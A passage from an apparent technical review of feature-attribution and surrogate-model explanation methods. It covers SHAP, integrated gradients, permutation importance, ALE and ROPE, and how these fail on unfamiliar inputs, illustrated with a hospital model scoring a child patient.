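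A second test used 10,000 records and four features. By construction, x₂ and x₃ have equally large effects of their own, but x₂ matters more overall because it also interacts with x₁. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9. The table compares their scores for three kinds of model, all about equally accurate on familiar data.

| Model | ALE: x₂, x₃ | Permutation: x₂, x₃ | SHAP: x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
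| Neural network | 1.63, 1.14 | 2.32, 1.58 | 1.34, 1.13 |
| Boosted trees | 1.56, 1.17 | 2.04, 1.77 | 1.20, 1.23 |
| Random forest | 1.65, 1.24 | 1.87, 2.01 | 1.05, 1.37 |

Each column is on its own scale, so only the order within a pair matters. ALE gives the right order for every model. Permutation gives the wrong order for the forest, and SHAP gives the wrong order for both kinds of tree model. When Zhu and Apley tested the models on records with independent features, the tree models extrapolated much less accurately than the network, which probably explains the difference.

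### Shuffling ranks instead of values

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) modify conditional permutation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, because adding shuffled prediction errors back to a feature can push it outside the range of the data. They convert each feature to its rank among the records and then to the matching point on a bell curve (a normal distribution). They predict the converted feature from the others, shuffle the errors, add them back, and convert the result into an original value. Since this last step uses the ranks, the new values stay between the lowest and highest in the data. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the old ones if the converted features are jointly normal, which means that the original features have a Gaussian copula. A second version uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the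 features with the same correlations.

Zhu and Apley tried both versions on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature model. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, their correct conditional importance is 0.033, down from 0.167 without correlation. That is below the 0.044 for x₇, which has only half their weight. The new scores nearly matched the correct values for linear models and networks, but varied more for random forests, which also predicted less accurately. An importance index they built from ALE differences was far from the correct values. Unlike the new scores, which add the differences before squaring, this index squares the small difference across each interval first, so its size depends on how finely the range is divided.

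The Boston Housing data has 13 features for 506 records of house values. A linear regression trained on these features and products of pairs of them did well on held-out houses, with an R² of 0.92. By ordinary permutation, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. Shuffling through ranks reduced this score to 0.72, while the knockoff version reduced it to 54. The crime rate's score fell from 95 to 0.65, and property tax and access to highways became the leading features.

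SHAP did no better on the same model. For one house, priced at $8,800 in the data and $6,000 by the model, it gave property tax a score of +$448,000. Several of the predictions behind that score were far outside the range of any house price, including one of minus a million dollars. This can happen because the model multiplies features together, and a spliced input can combine two large values that never occur together.

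Extrapolation affected the random forest much less on these data. A forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so it cannot return a price far outside those in the data, although it can still be wrong. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the linear model was safe and the forest was not, so no type of model is safe in general. Plotting the predictions on the altered records, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, takes little effort and can be added to any of these methods. This check would reveal the negative house price but not a wrong prediction that looks plausible.

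Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise for SHAP. They replace missing features at random but use only the spliced inputs that a separate classifier accepts as realistic. This protects the scores from wild extrapolation but still gives unused features some credit. In the example with the output x₁, suppose the classifier accepts patients whose two measurements differ by less than 1. Lack of oxygen then gets a score of about 0.75, compared with 0.9 under fully realistic replacement and 0 under random replacement.

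### When the input being explained is itself unfamiliar

All these repairs keep the altered inputs close to the training data. That helps when the original input describes an ordinary adult, but the four-year-old is not close to the training data even before any alteration.

An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how well realistic replacement can explain predictions on unusual inputs in ideal conditions. They generated records with 20 features. In 99% of the records, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features had the opposite value from the rest. A detector learned to identify these odd records without error, and the correct explanation of each one was that its first five features disagreed with the others. Random replacement failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of the explanations when noise was lowest and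 in two-thirds when it was highest, because splicing in values from other records kept creating odd records. Realistic replacement failed far less often.

But the researchers drew the replacements from the formula that had generated the data, and that formula also covered the odd records. The hospital has no such formula for children. Using realistic replacement to measure what the child box contributed requires data on how ill children with pneumonia usually are, and all the available records are of adults.

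In the toy model, much then depends on a guess. The child has severity 0.5, the untrained weight c is −0.8, and the child's score is 0.1. If adults have an average severity of 0.5, their average score is also 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of −0.4 between the box and the severity.

- Random replacement gives the ticked box the severities of adults. The box scores −0.4 and severity scores 0.
- A generator trained on adults may return an adult, with the box no longer ticked, whatever it was told to keep. The box then scores −0.2 and so does severity.
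- Exact matching, which averages over the records that share the known values, finds no records with the box ticked. If the hospital adds the child's own record, and no adult has exactly her severity, she matches only herself. Both features again score −0.2.

Yeh and colleagues describe the last result as a general flaw. When each of an input's values is unique in the data, exact matching gives every feature the same score, even if the features affect the model's output differently. Unfamiliar inputs are especially likely to have such values.

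*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses the nearest records in place of exact matches, so it always produces an answer. But if the records are all from adults and the patient is a young girl, the adults nearest to her in breathing rate may be the ones struggling for air, because young children breathe faster than adults. The method would then fill in her other measurements from very sick people. Papillon and colleagues advise checking the generator first, but this does not help if the check uses held-out adults.

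The other repairs don't resolve this case either. ALE is defined only within the range of the training data, and the child box has the same value in every training record, so there is no interval over which to compute an effect. The rank method has no rank for a ticked box. Taufiq and colleagues define their compromise only for inputs inside the region that the classifier accepts. The hospital could enlarge that region to include her, but it couldn't tell from the records what else the region should then contain.

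Her prediction depends on the model's behaviour outside the training data, so an explanation that left out that behaviour would miss the reason for the prediction. In this respect the case for random replacement is stronger for her than for an adult, since critics object to the method because its scores depend on the same behaviour. The −0.4 for the child box correctly reflects the untrained weight. With more than two features, however, random replacement would mix her values with adults' values in many ways, and each mixture could activate another untrained weight that has nothing to do with her.

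SHAP has a further problem if the network has defaulted to a constant guess. Her prediction then equals the average, so the scores must add up to zero, but they need not all be zero. A splice that keeps only one or two of her measurements looks more like an adult, so the network responds to it more strongly than it does to her. SHAP can therefore produce sizeable positive and negative scores even though her details hardly affected the prediction.

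The hospital can avoid these guesses by making a narrower claim. It can untick the box, leave the rest of the form unchanged, and report that the model's output rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Both numbers are actual model outputs, one for the child and one for an adult with the same severity, so the reader can see exactly what is being compared.

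## What a feature score does not say about other inputs

The hospital may also want to know whether the four-year-old's predicted risk would rise if her pneumonia got slightly worse overnight. People often take a positive feature score for severity to mean that greater severity would raise the predicted risk. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, cannot guarantee that this inference is correct.

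### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to fix a problem with plain slopes. Their example is the one-input model 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a method that uses only the slope gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

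Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x and averages the slopes along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In practice, a program takes 20 to 300 steps along the path and computes the slopes at each, which normally requires the network's weights.

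The baseline matters as much here as it does for SHAP. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. Any black pixel in the photograph then scores 0, however the network uses it, because x_i − x′_i is 0.

In the toy version of the hospital's model, the child has severity 0.5 and the model outputs 0.1. If the baseline is an adult with severity 0, the neuron stays off for the first two-thirds of the path. Severity then gets a score of 0.5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.2) = 0.37, and the child box gets 1/3 × (−0.8) = −0.27. If the baseline is an adult with severity 0.5, severity gets 0 and the box gets −0.4. The path also passes through records where the box is two-thirds ticked, which is impossible on a real form. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that Shapley methods run the model on combinations very different from its training data, but a straight path can have the same problem.

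### Completeness and linearity

Integrated gradients and SHAP share two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction:

Σ_j φ_j(f, x) = f(x) − f(x′).

For SHAP, the last term is the average prediction over the baseline records. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores:

φ_j(a·f + b·g, x) = a·φ_j(f, x) + b·φ_j(g, x).

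Completeness is attractive when the exact output matters. If a model sets an insurance premium, for example, a customer may want an account of every dollar. But the two properties don't determine how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, while Shapley values give each input 0.5.

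Researchers later found counterexamples to the original paper's claim that only integrated gradients has certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the claim with four sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. One set includes both linearity and completeness. These results are a reason to prefer integrated gradients to its rivals, but completeness is part of the difficulty with predicting other outputs.

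For example, the two one-feature models in the table both output 0 at the baseline of 0, and 1 at the input of 1.

| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Slope at 1 | Score at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 1.08 | 1 | 0.88 | −1 | 1 |

There is only one feature, so completeness assigns it the whole difference of 1 in both models. The score therefore can't be used to tell the models apart, even though a small increase in x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other.

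### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem extends to every method that is complete and linear. They treat the reading of feature scores as a test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input. For example, H₁ might be that the output rises when breathing rate increases slightly, and H₀ that it falls. The test receives the scores and chooses a hypothesis, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing H₁ across all models for which H₁ is true, and its specificity is the same for H₀. The theorem states that

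sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. So no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem applies to moderately rich classes of models. Such a class must include models that behave in either way near the input and can be adjusted elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses concern, because otherwise adjusting the model elsewhere would not affect the scores.

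The proof can use models that are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σ_j f_j(x_j). Linearity lets one score each function separately, and completeness then gives

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j(X′_j) over the baseline.

The score depends only on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline. We can therefore build two models with the same value at x_j, one rising there and the other falling, and adjust them farther away until their baseline averages match. Both models then get the same scores and make the same prediction for x, so a test that uses only this information returns "rises" with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p.

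Bilodeau and colleagues apply this result to identifying spurious features and to recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. If a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant's income has a negative score, the applicant can't conclude that a slightly higher income would help. A score can also be positive where the output is falling. For example, if a model's output zigzags evenly between 0 and 1, with a baseline average of 0.5, the score is positive wherever the output is above 0.5, and the output is falling at half of those inputs.

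A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, and training might rarely produce such models, so the theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that experiments had already shown many cases in which attribution methods failed.

The theorem also applies to familiar inputs, but for an ordinary adult, the hospital can compare the model's predictions with what happened to similar patients. If the predictions match the outcomes and sicker patients died more often, the model's output probably rises with severity near that input. The hospital has no such evidence for the four-year-old, so it can only guess about nearby inputs from the scores.

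### Where a score or a slope is enough

If the hospital knows the model is linear, it can infer from the scores how the model behaves on other inputs. Each feature's score is then its weight times its distance from the baseline value, so dividing the score by that distance gives the weight, unless the distance is zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends this to nearly linear models. It covers methods that are complete and linear, give unused features a score of zero, and change only moderately when the model changes. Their scores equal the slopes times the distances from the baseline, plus an error whose maximum size is proportional to the model's greatest curvature. The second model in the table curves enough for this error to reverse the sign.

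Plain slopes are not complete, so the theorem leaves them alone, and for a small enough change they give the right direction whenever they are not zero. The difficulty is knowing how small is small enough. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. By this standard, a slope is uninformative even if one knows that the model is never steeper than some limit, because the slope could be completely different a tiny distance away. It becomes informative if one also knows that the slope can't change quickly. If it changes by at most β per unit, then

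|f(x + h) − f(x) − f′(x)·h| ≤ βh²/2.

For 3x − 2x², β is 4. Extrapolating from the slope at 1 gives an output of 0.9 at 1.1. The true output is 0.88, so the error is 0.02, the largest the bound allows.

Someone with the weights of a ReLU network can calculate how far the input can move before a neuron switches on or off and the slope changes. In the toy model, when the child box is ticked, the neuron is on at every severity above 0, so the slope is 0.2 for every child.

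Günther and colleagues reach similar conclusions for SHAP, which is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth has a known limit. For trees of unlimited depth, it remains uninformative even with explanations for any finite number of inputs. Whether SHAP is informative also depends on the distribution of the data. For two features and models that are constant within each square of a grid, SHAP is informative when the data fill the grid. If the two features are always equal, the data lie on the diagonal and SHAP can become uninformative, because changing the model away from the diagonal can produce any desired scores without altering its predictions on the data.

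This standard is strict because it requires an explanation to rule something out with certainty. A score could still make one hypothesis more likely than another if the reader has reason to think that strange models are rare. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments for future work. They also accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

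### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The hospital would choose which measurements may change and by how much, draw altered records at random from that range, and run the model on each. This requires only the model's outputs.

The cost depends on the question. To estimate in what share of the altered records the risk rises, 738 random records are enough to be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the number of features. It is much harder to find out whether any allowed change would bring the risk below some threshold, because the changes that do so may occupy a tiny part of the range. If they occupy a share p, the number of queries needed for a 90% chance of finding one is

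n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p).

Suppose the successful changes span 40% of the allowed range of each feature. With one feature, five queries are enough. With ten features, p, the share of allowed changes that succeed, is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and the search takes about 22,000 queries. With 20 features, it takes about 210 million. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise find that the number of direct queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Even after 22,000 failures, the hospital could not be sure that no successful change exists, because p might be smaller than it assumed.

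For the four-year-old, direct queries have a clear advantage over feature scores because they need neither a baseline nor data on other children. If the hospital enters severities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with the box ticked, the toy model returns 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which shows how its prediction changes if she gets slightly worse. A deep network that defaulted to a constant guess would have returned about 0.10 each time.

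The hospital cannot tell from the queries whether any of these figures is right, because a network with c = 0.8 fits the adult records equally well and would have given much higher figures. The hospital also has to choose which changes are realistic. In a deep network with many inputs, a range taken from adult records might include combinations of values that no child could have, so it would be better to ask a paediatrician.

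### How defenders of feature scores reply

Taimeskhanov and Garreau agree that completeness is too restrictive, and propose keeping linearity and rebuilding feature attribution without it. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, choose scores for those, and treat other models as sums of such functions. For two features between 0 and 1, one choice gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

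which is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second varies. This does not solve the problem in the table. If the two models simply ignore a second feature, both still score 1 for the first. The framework also requires that a tiny change in a model's outputs have only a tiny effect on its scores. Slopes do not meet this requirement. Adding 0.001·sin(1,000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1.

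*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes SHAP's known failures to the value function, the rule that sets the model's output when only some of the features are known, rather than to Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) redefines the scores to avoid some of those failures. The theorem still applies to any new rule if the resulting scores remain complete and linear in the model's output.

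A more modest defence is that scores are useful to readers who know what they measure. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics, which summarise something complicated in a few numbers and need careful interpretation. An average income, for example, is useful but doesn't show what any one person earns. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a checklist for reporting the baseline and the value function, and *Null importance* (2026) explains that even the meaning of a zero score depends on the value function. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes a narrower question and divides up the change between two specified inputs. The hospital could at least use it to examine the change it cares about, between the child today and the same child slightly sicker.

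Sullivan argues in *SIDEs* that an explanation need not be strictly true to be useful, because science often uses deliberate distortions. That is fair, but physicists who ignore friction usually know when it matters. When an input is unfamiliar, the hospital has no comparable knowledge of where a simplified explanation stops working.

The strongest positive result is a safe way to discard features using their average SHAP scores over many inputs. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that it can be a mistake to drop a feature because its scores are small across the data, as analysts often do. In their example, the data lie on a ring, and the model's output clearly depends on a feature that scores exactly 0 at every point of the ring. The scores are 0 because the model's values off the ring cancel them. The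 paper proposes shuffling every column of the data independently and computing the scores on the shuffled records. It proves that a feature can be safely dropped if its average score there is small, even with the approximation that most SHAP software uses.

The guarantee covers new combinations of values that occur in the data, but not new values. The child box is never ticked in the hospital's records, so shuffling its column changes nothing and its score is 0 for every record. The hospital could safely drop the box for adults, but not for the four-year-old.

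## Simpler models used as stand-ins

Feature scores describe one prediction and may not apply to others. A surrogate model, by contrast, returns its own output for every input, so anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs and find where the surrogate differs from the black-box model.

### Fitting, checking and reading a surrogate

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the usual procedure. An analyst trains a black-box model, runs it on a chosen set of records, and then trains an interpretable model to reproduce the black box's outputs instead of the real outcomes. The interpretable model may be a decision tree, a short list of if-then rules or a linear formula. LIME is a local version, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. Researchers with access to a network's internals can also build a surrogate by compressing its activations and leaving the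 rest of the network unchanged.

Next comes a check of how well the two models agree. For models that output a class, agreement is usually the share of inputs on which both give the same answer. For models that output a probability, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures disagreement as

D = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from μ,

where f is the original model, g is the surrogate and μ is the distribution of inputs chosen for the test. If D is small, people read the surrogate as an account of the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists versions that measure agreement separately for each class or only near one input.

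The choice of μ can change the result greatly. Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, picked 50 inputs where it was almost undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The average squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a radius of 0.3 of the input being explained. Each neighbourhood was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of its two dimensions, so only about 4% of the test points lay within that radius, and they had little effect on the overall average. Inputs on the border between classes are probably hard for a surrogate, but they are also the ones people tend to ask about.

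A surrogate that agrees closely with a network can still be wrong about patients. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a network's predictions but predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Two measurements that always move together

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses a two-feature example to show that a surrogate can match a model on all the available data and still rely on the wrong feature. In a hospital version of this example, breathing rate and lack of oxygen are perfectly correlated in the patient records. The network labels a patient high-risk when lack of oxygen is at or above average, while the surrogate does so when breathing rate is at or above average. They agree on every patient in the records, so no test on those records can reveal that the surrogate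 uses a measurement the network ignores.

If the two measurements became independent, and each were above average half the time, the rules would agree on only 50% of patients. Agreement also falls when the correlation merely weakens. For measurements that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the fraction of patients on whom the rules disagree is arccos(ρ)/π, which is 14% at a correlation of 0.9. The rules would disagree about patients like the four-year-old, who breathes fast by adult standards but may have normal oxygen.

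The problem is worse when a feature never varies in the records. A tree trained only on adults cannot split on the child box, so it would score the four-year-old as an adult. In the toy model, the surrogate "the score equals the severity" fails for her in the same way.

### Fitting for the worst shift

Lakkaraju and colleagues respond by fitting the surrogate to shifted data as well. Their method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), looks for the surrogate E that does best under the worst shift in a chosen set:

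minimise over E: max over δ in Δ of [ average over x of L(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ].

B is the black box, L measures disagreement, δ is a shift applied to the records, and Δ is the set of allowed shifts, which move a few features by a limited amount. The single worst shift across all records is hard to compute, so the method uses the worst shift for each record instead, which gives an upper bound on the disagreement. For a linear surrogate, the method repeatedly estimates the shift that would increase the disagreement most and adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce that disagreement. For a rule-based surrogate, it tries a random sample of shifts and uses the one that produces the most disagreement.

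In the two-measurement example, one allowed shift lowers x₂ but not x₁. This changes some of the network's answers but none of the surrogate's, so the method would rank a rule based on x₂ higher. More generally, Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if a surrogate's average error under these record-by-record shifts is at most ε, then its response to an allowed change in any one feature differs from the black box's by at most 2ε on average.

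The method was tested on records of defendants released on bail, school students and hospital patients. Each dataset came from two places, such as two states. Surrogates for a five-layer network were fitted on records from one place, and their agreement with the network was measured in both. MUSE, an earlier method, fits rules to the training records only.

| Surrogate | Bail: first place, second place | School | Health |
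|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.57 | 0.81, 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.59 | 0.83, 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.73, 0.71 | 0.84, 0.78 |

The several rule sets did best everywhere, and lost 3% to 7% of their agreement with the network in the new place, compared with 12% to 23% for the older methods. The size of the drop is a poor measure by itself, because the single linear model lost nothing on the school records but agreed with the network on only 57% of students to begin with. The comparison also puts LIME at a disadvantage, since it normally fits a new formula for every prediction and here had to cover the whole dataset with a handful of formulas. Even the best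 surrogate disagreed with the network on 23% of the defendants in the second state.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether explanations match the model's actual reasons. They used a logistic regression as the black box because its known weights provide a correct explanation to compare against, which a real network lacks. They then built explanations of it from the shifted bail data. The distance between the true weights and the explanation's was 2.7 for ROPE, 4.4 for LIME and 4.3 for SHAP.

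The method needs no records of children, because the network will score an adult's record with the child box ticked. The hospital only has to include that change in Δ. But the surrogate must also be able to express what the network does there. In the toy model with c = −0.8, an adult's score is x and a child's is 0.2x. Among linear formulas, the one with the smallest worst error over both groups is

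0.2 + 0.6x − 0.4y.

The new surrogate gives the four-year-old 0.1, as the network does. But it is off by up to 0.2 for adults, for whom the old surrogate was perfect, and its slope is 0.6, while the network's is 1 for adults and 0.2 for children. A surrogate with separate formulas for children and adults would avoid these errors.

If records from the new source exist, the surrogate can be fitted to them too. *ShapShift* (2026) grows surrogate trees on old and new records together to explain why a network's average prediction has changed. Trees grown in the ordinary way often left too much of the change unexplained to be usable. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the shift that explanation methods themselves cause when they alter inputs, by repeatedly refitting the surrogate on the altered inputs.

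### Compressing a bracket-matching network

A surrogate made from the network's own activations keeps most of the original network, which might make it safer. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task with a known solution. The inputs were strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 open at once. The network had to predict each closing bracket, and the researchers scored it on those at least ten positions away from their matching opening brackets.

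They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings. Each layer had one attention head, the part that decides which earlier positions to take information from. The head computes a list of 32 numbers called a query for the current position i, and a similar list called a key for each position j that it can draw on. The weight it gives to position j is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ).

The trained networks resembled an algorithm that people had already written by hand. The first layer counts the open brackets at each position, and the second uses this count to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

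Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways.

- **Projection** keeps only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
- **Clustering** replaces each key or query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- **One-hot attention** gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and none to the others.

Projection and clustering take their directions and typical values from 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention uses no data.

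On strings whose pattern of opening and closing appeared in training, projecting from 32 dimensions to four left nearly 100% of the predictions unchanged. On new patterns, the original network was still almost perfect, but the projected version often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the network performs badly on them. Clustering produced the same problem. The version with one-hot attention matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, and differed from it only on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the one-hot version was slightly more accurate.

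The new patterns are not strictly out-of-distribution, because so many patterns are possible that almost every fresh string from the training source has a new one. Results on such strings were nearly the same as on the long new patterns, so that part of the gap arose because the familiar test was too easy. The deeper strings are truly outside the training distribution, and both kinds of error appeared on them. An eight-dimensional projection failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original model still succeeded.

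### Why a surrogate can err in both directions

Projection keeps the information that varies most in the data used to fit it, so it may lose information that matters on other inputs. In the bracket network, one prominent direction encoded whether the depth was odd or even. Matching brackets always have an even number of symbols between them, so this information narrows the search and may be enough for an easy string. The simplified versions kept it but blurred finer differences in depth. Their wrong predictions were usually an even number of places away from the right position.

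For the hospital, a projection fitted to adult records would drop the child box completely, because it doesn't vary.

One-hot attention has the opposite problem because it removes a flaw in the original network. On deep strings, the original often gave the right bracket the highest score, but too much weight went to other positions. Suppose the right bracket scores 3 and every other position scores 1. With five other positions, the right bracket gets 60% of the weight. With thirty, it gets only 20%, and the layer passes on mostly irrelevant information. One-hot attention gives the right bracket 100% in both cases. The simplified network therefore works better than the original and is less useful for explaining the original's mistakes.

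A formula extracted from a network can also make the network seem more accurate than it is. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), researchers trained a network to predict a property of dark-matter halos, held back the 20% with the highest values, and extracted a formula from the network. On the training data, the formula's average error was 0.081 and the network's was 0.063. On the held-back halos, the formula's error was 0.089, but the network's rose to 0.142. The formula may be better physics, but anyone who used it to predict the network's errors on those halos would have greatly underestimated them.

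### Which tasks show the largest gaps

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on code. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant, though the test compared averages from only three trained networks.

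The gap was small for spaces and for reserved words such as "return", which a network can often predict from the last few characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, where the network has to find one particular place in the text. Simplifying one head cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages. That head appeared to belong to an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

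The researchers found no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. They suggest that in real code, unlike in random brackets, other clues nearby indicate which bracket comes next. They also found no gap when a network that turned instructions into commands was given the word "jump" in new combinations. Earlier work had found that networks that succeed at this represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to the familiar verbs would probably work for it too. A small gap reappeared on command sequences longer than those in training.

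These networks are small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole set of components at once could produce larger gaps. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) similarly found that replacing a few late layers of image models with simplified versions did little harm on ordinary tests, but replacing all of them was harmful.

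### Refitting on the new inputs

Fitting a surrogate to the new inputs should help if it fails because it was fitted to the wrong data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this on language models in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. Their surrogates reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions in a learned dictionary. They found that distribution shift rotates the directions in which the activations are strongest away from those the dictionary covers. Their method rotates the dictionary to match and then refits it, using about 2,000 lists of activations from the new inputs and no labels.

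The table shows how much the language model's prediction error changed (ideally zero) when a surrogate replaced its real activations on prompts designed to provoke false statements.

| Language model | Original surrogate | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.047 | 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.035 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.060 |

The improvement was large only in the smallest model. Rotation without refitting made the GPT-2 surrogate worse at identifying which features affected the output, even though its directions then matched the new data exactly. The hospital also has too little data, because the method needs many lists of activations and one four-year-old provides only one.

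*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) describes a method for turning small transformers into short, readable programs. The transformers had trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols, but the researchers simplified and checked the programs on inputs of up to 150. They required the program and the transformer to give identical answers on at least 90% of inputs. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the transformers handled longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed for every transformer that broke down on longer inputs, and these are the ones an investigator would most want to understand.

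### Borrowing another model

Someone without access to a model's weights may study an open model in its place. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models, including GPT-4o and several open ones, on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement by the squared correlation, which is 1 when one model's results predict the other's perfectly. The median across pairs of models was 0.72 for confidence in "yes" over "no", 0.45 for the change in that confidence when the researchers deleted a sentence, and 0.17 for the change when they deleted a single word.

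Part of the gap arises because any two competent models separate true statements from false ones. Among questions with the answer "true", the median was 0.50 for confidence and 0.43 for deleted sentences. Still, two models that give the same answers may depend on different words.

Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model used as a stand-in for GPT-4o, was more reliable when one sentence in the prompt clearly determined the answer. On the third of prompts where this was most true, it identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. On the other prompts, it did so 47% of the time.

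### Reporting agreement with its range

A surrogate's rate of agreement with the original model means little unless readers know which inputs it was measured on. Researchers who present a surrogate should report which inputs they fitted it to and which they tested it on, and give a separate figure for unfamiliar inputs. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does part of this. It reports that a simplified model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases, and that the test used 50 prompts for each stage of the task, so readers can see that the figure doesn't cover other prompts.

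The test inputs should also be possible. When Burger made test records by adding random noise to US census data, 73% of them broke a physical limit, for example by having a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not reduce that share.

A surrogate can match the original model on every sampled input and still differ on others. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), which studies networks built so that their computation can be written out as code, describes a counting program that passed every sampled test but failed on an input found by an automatic verifier. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a surrogate can conclude only that they did not find one in the surrogate.

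The hospital can also measure agreement for children, because this requires only the network's outputs. The four-year-old's record is enough to reject "the score equals the severity", which gives 0.5 when the network gives 0.1. It is not enough to reject 0.2 + 0.6x − 0.4y, which gives 0.1 as well. To reject that formula, the hospital would have to enter a slightly sicker child's record too. Raising the severity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the formula's score by 0.06 but the network's by 0.02.

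## Predicting behaviour on new inputs from internal mechanisms

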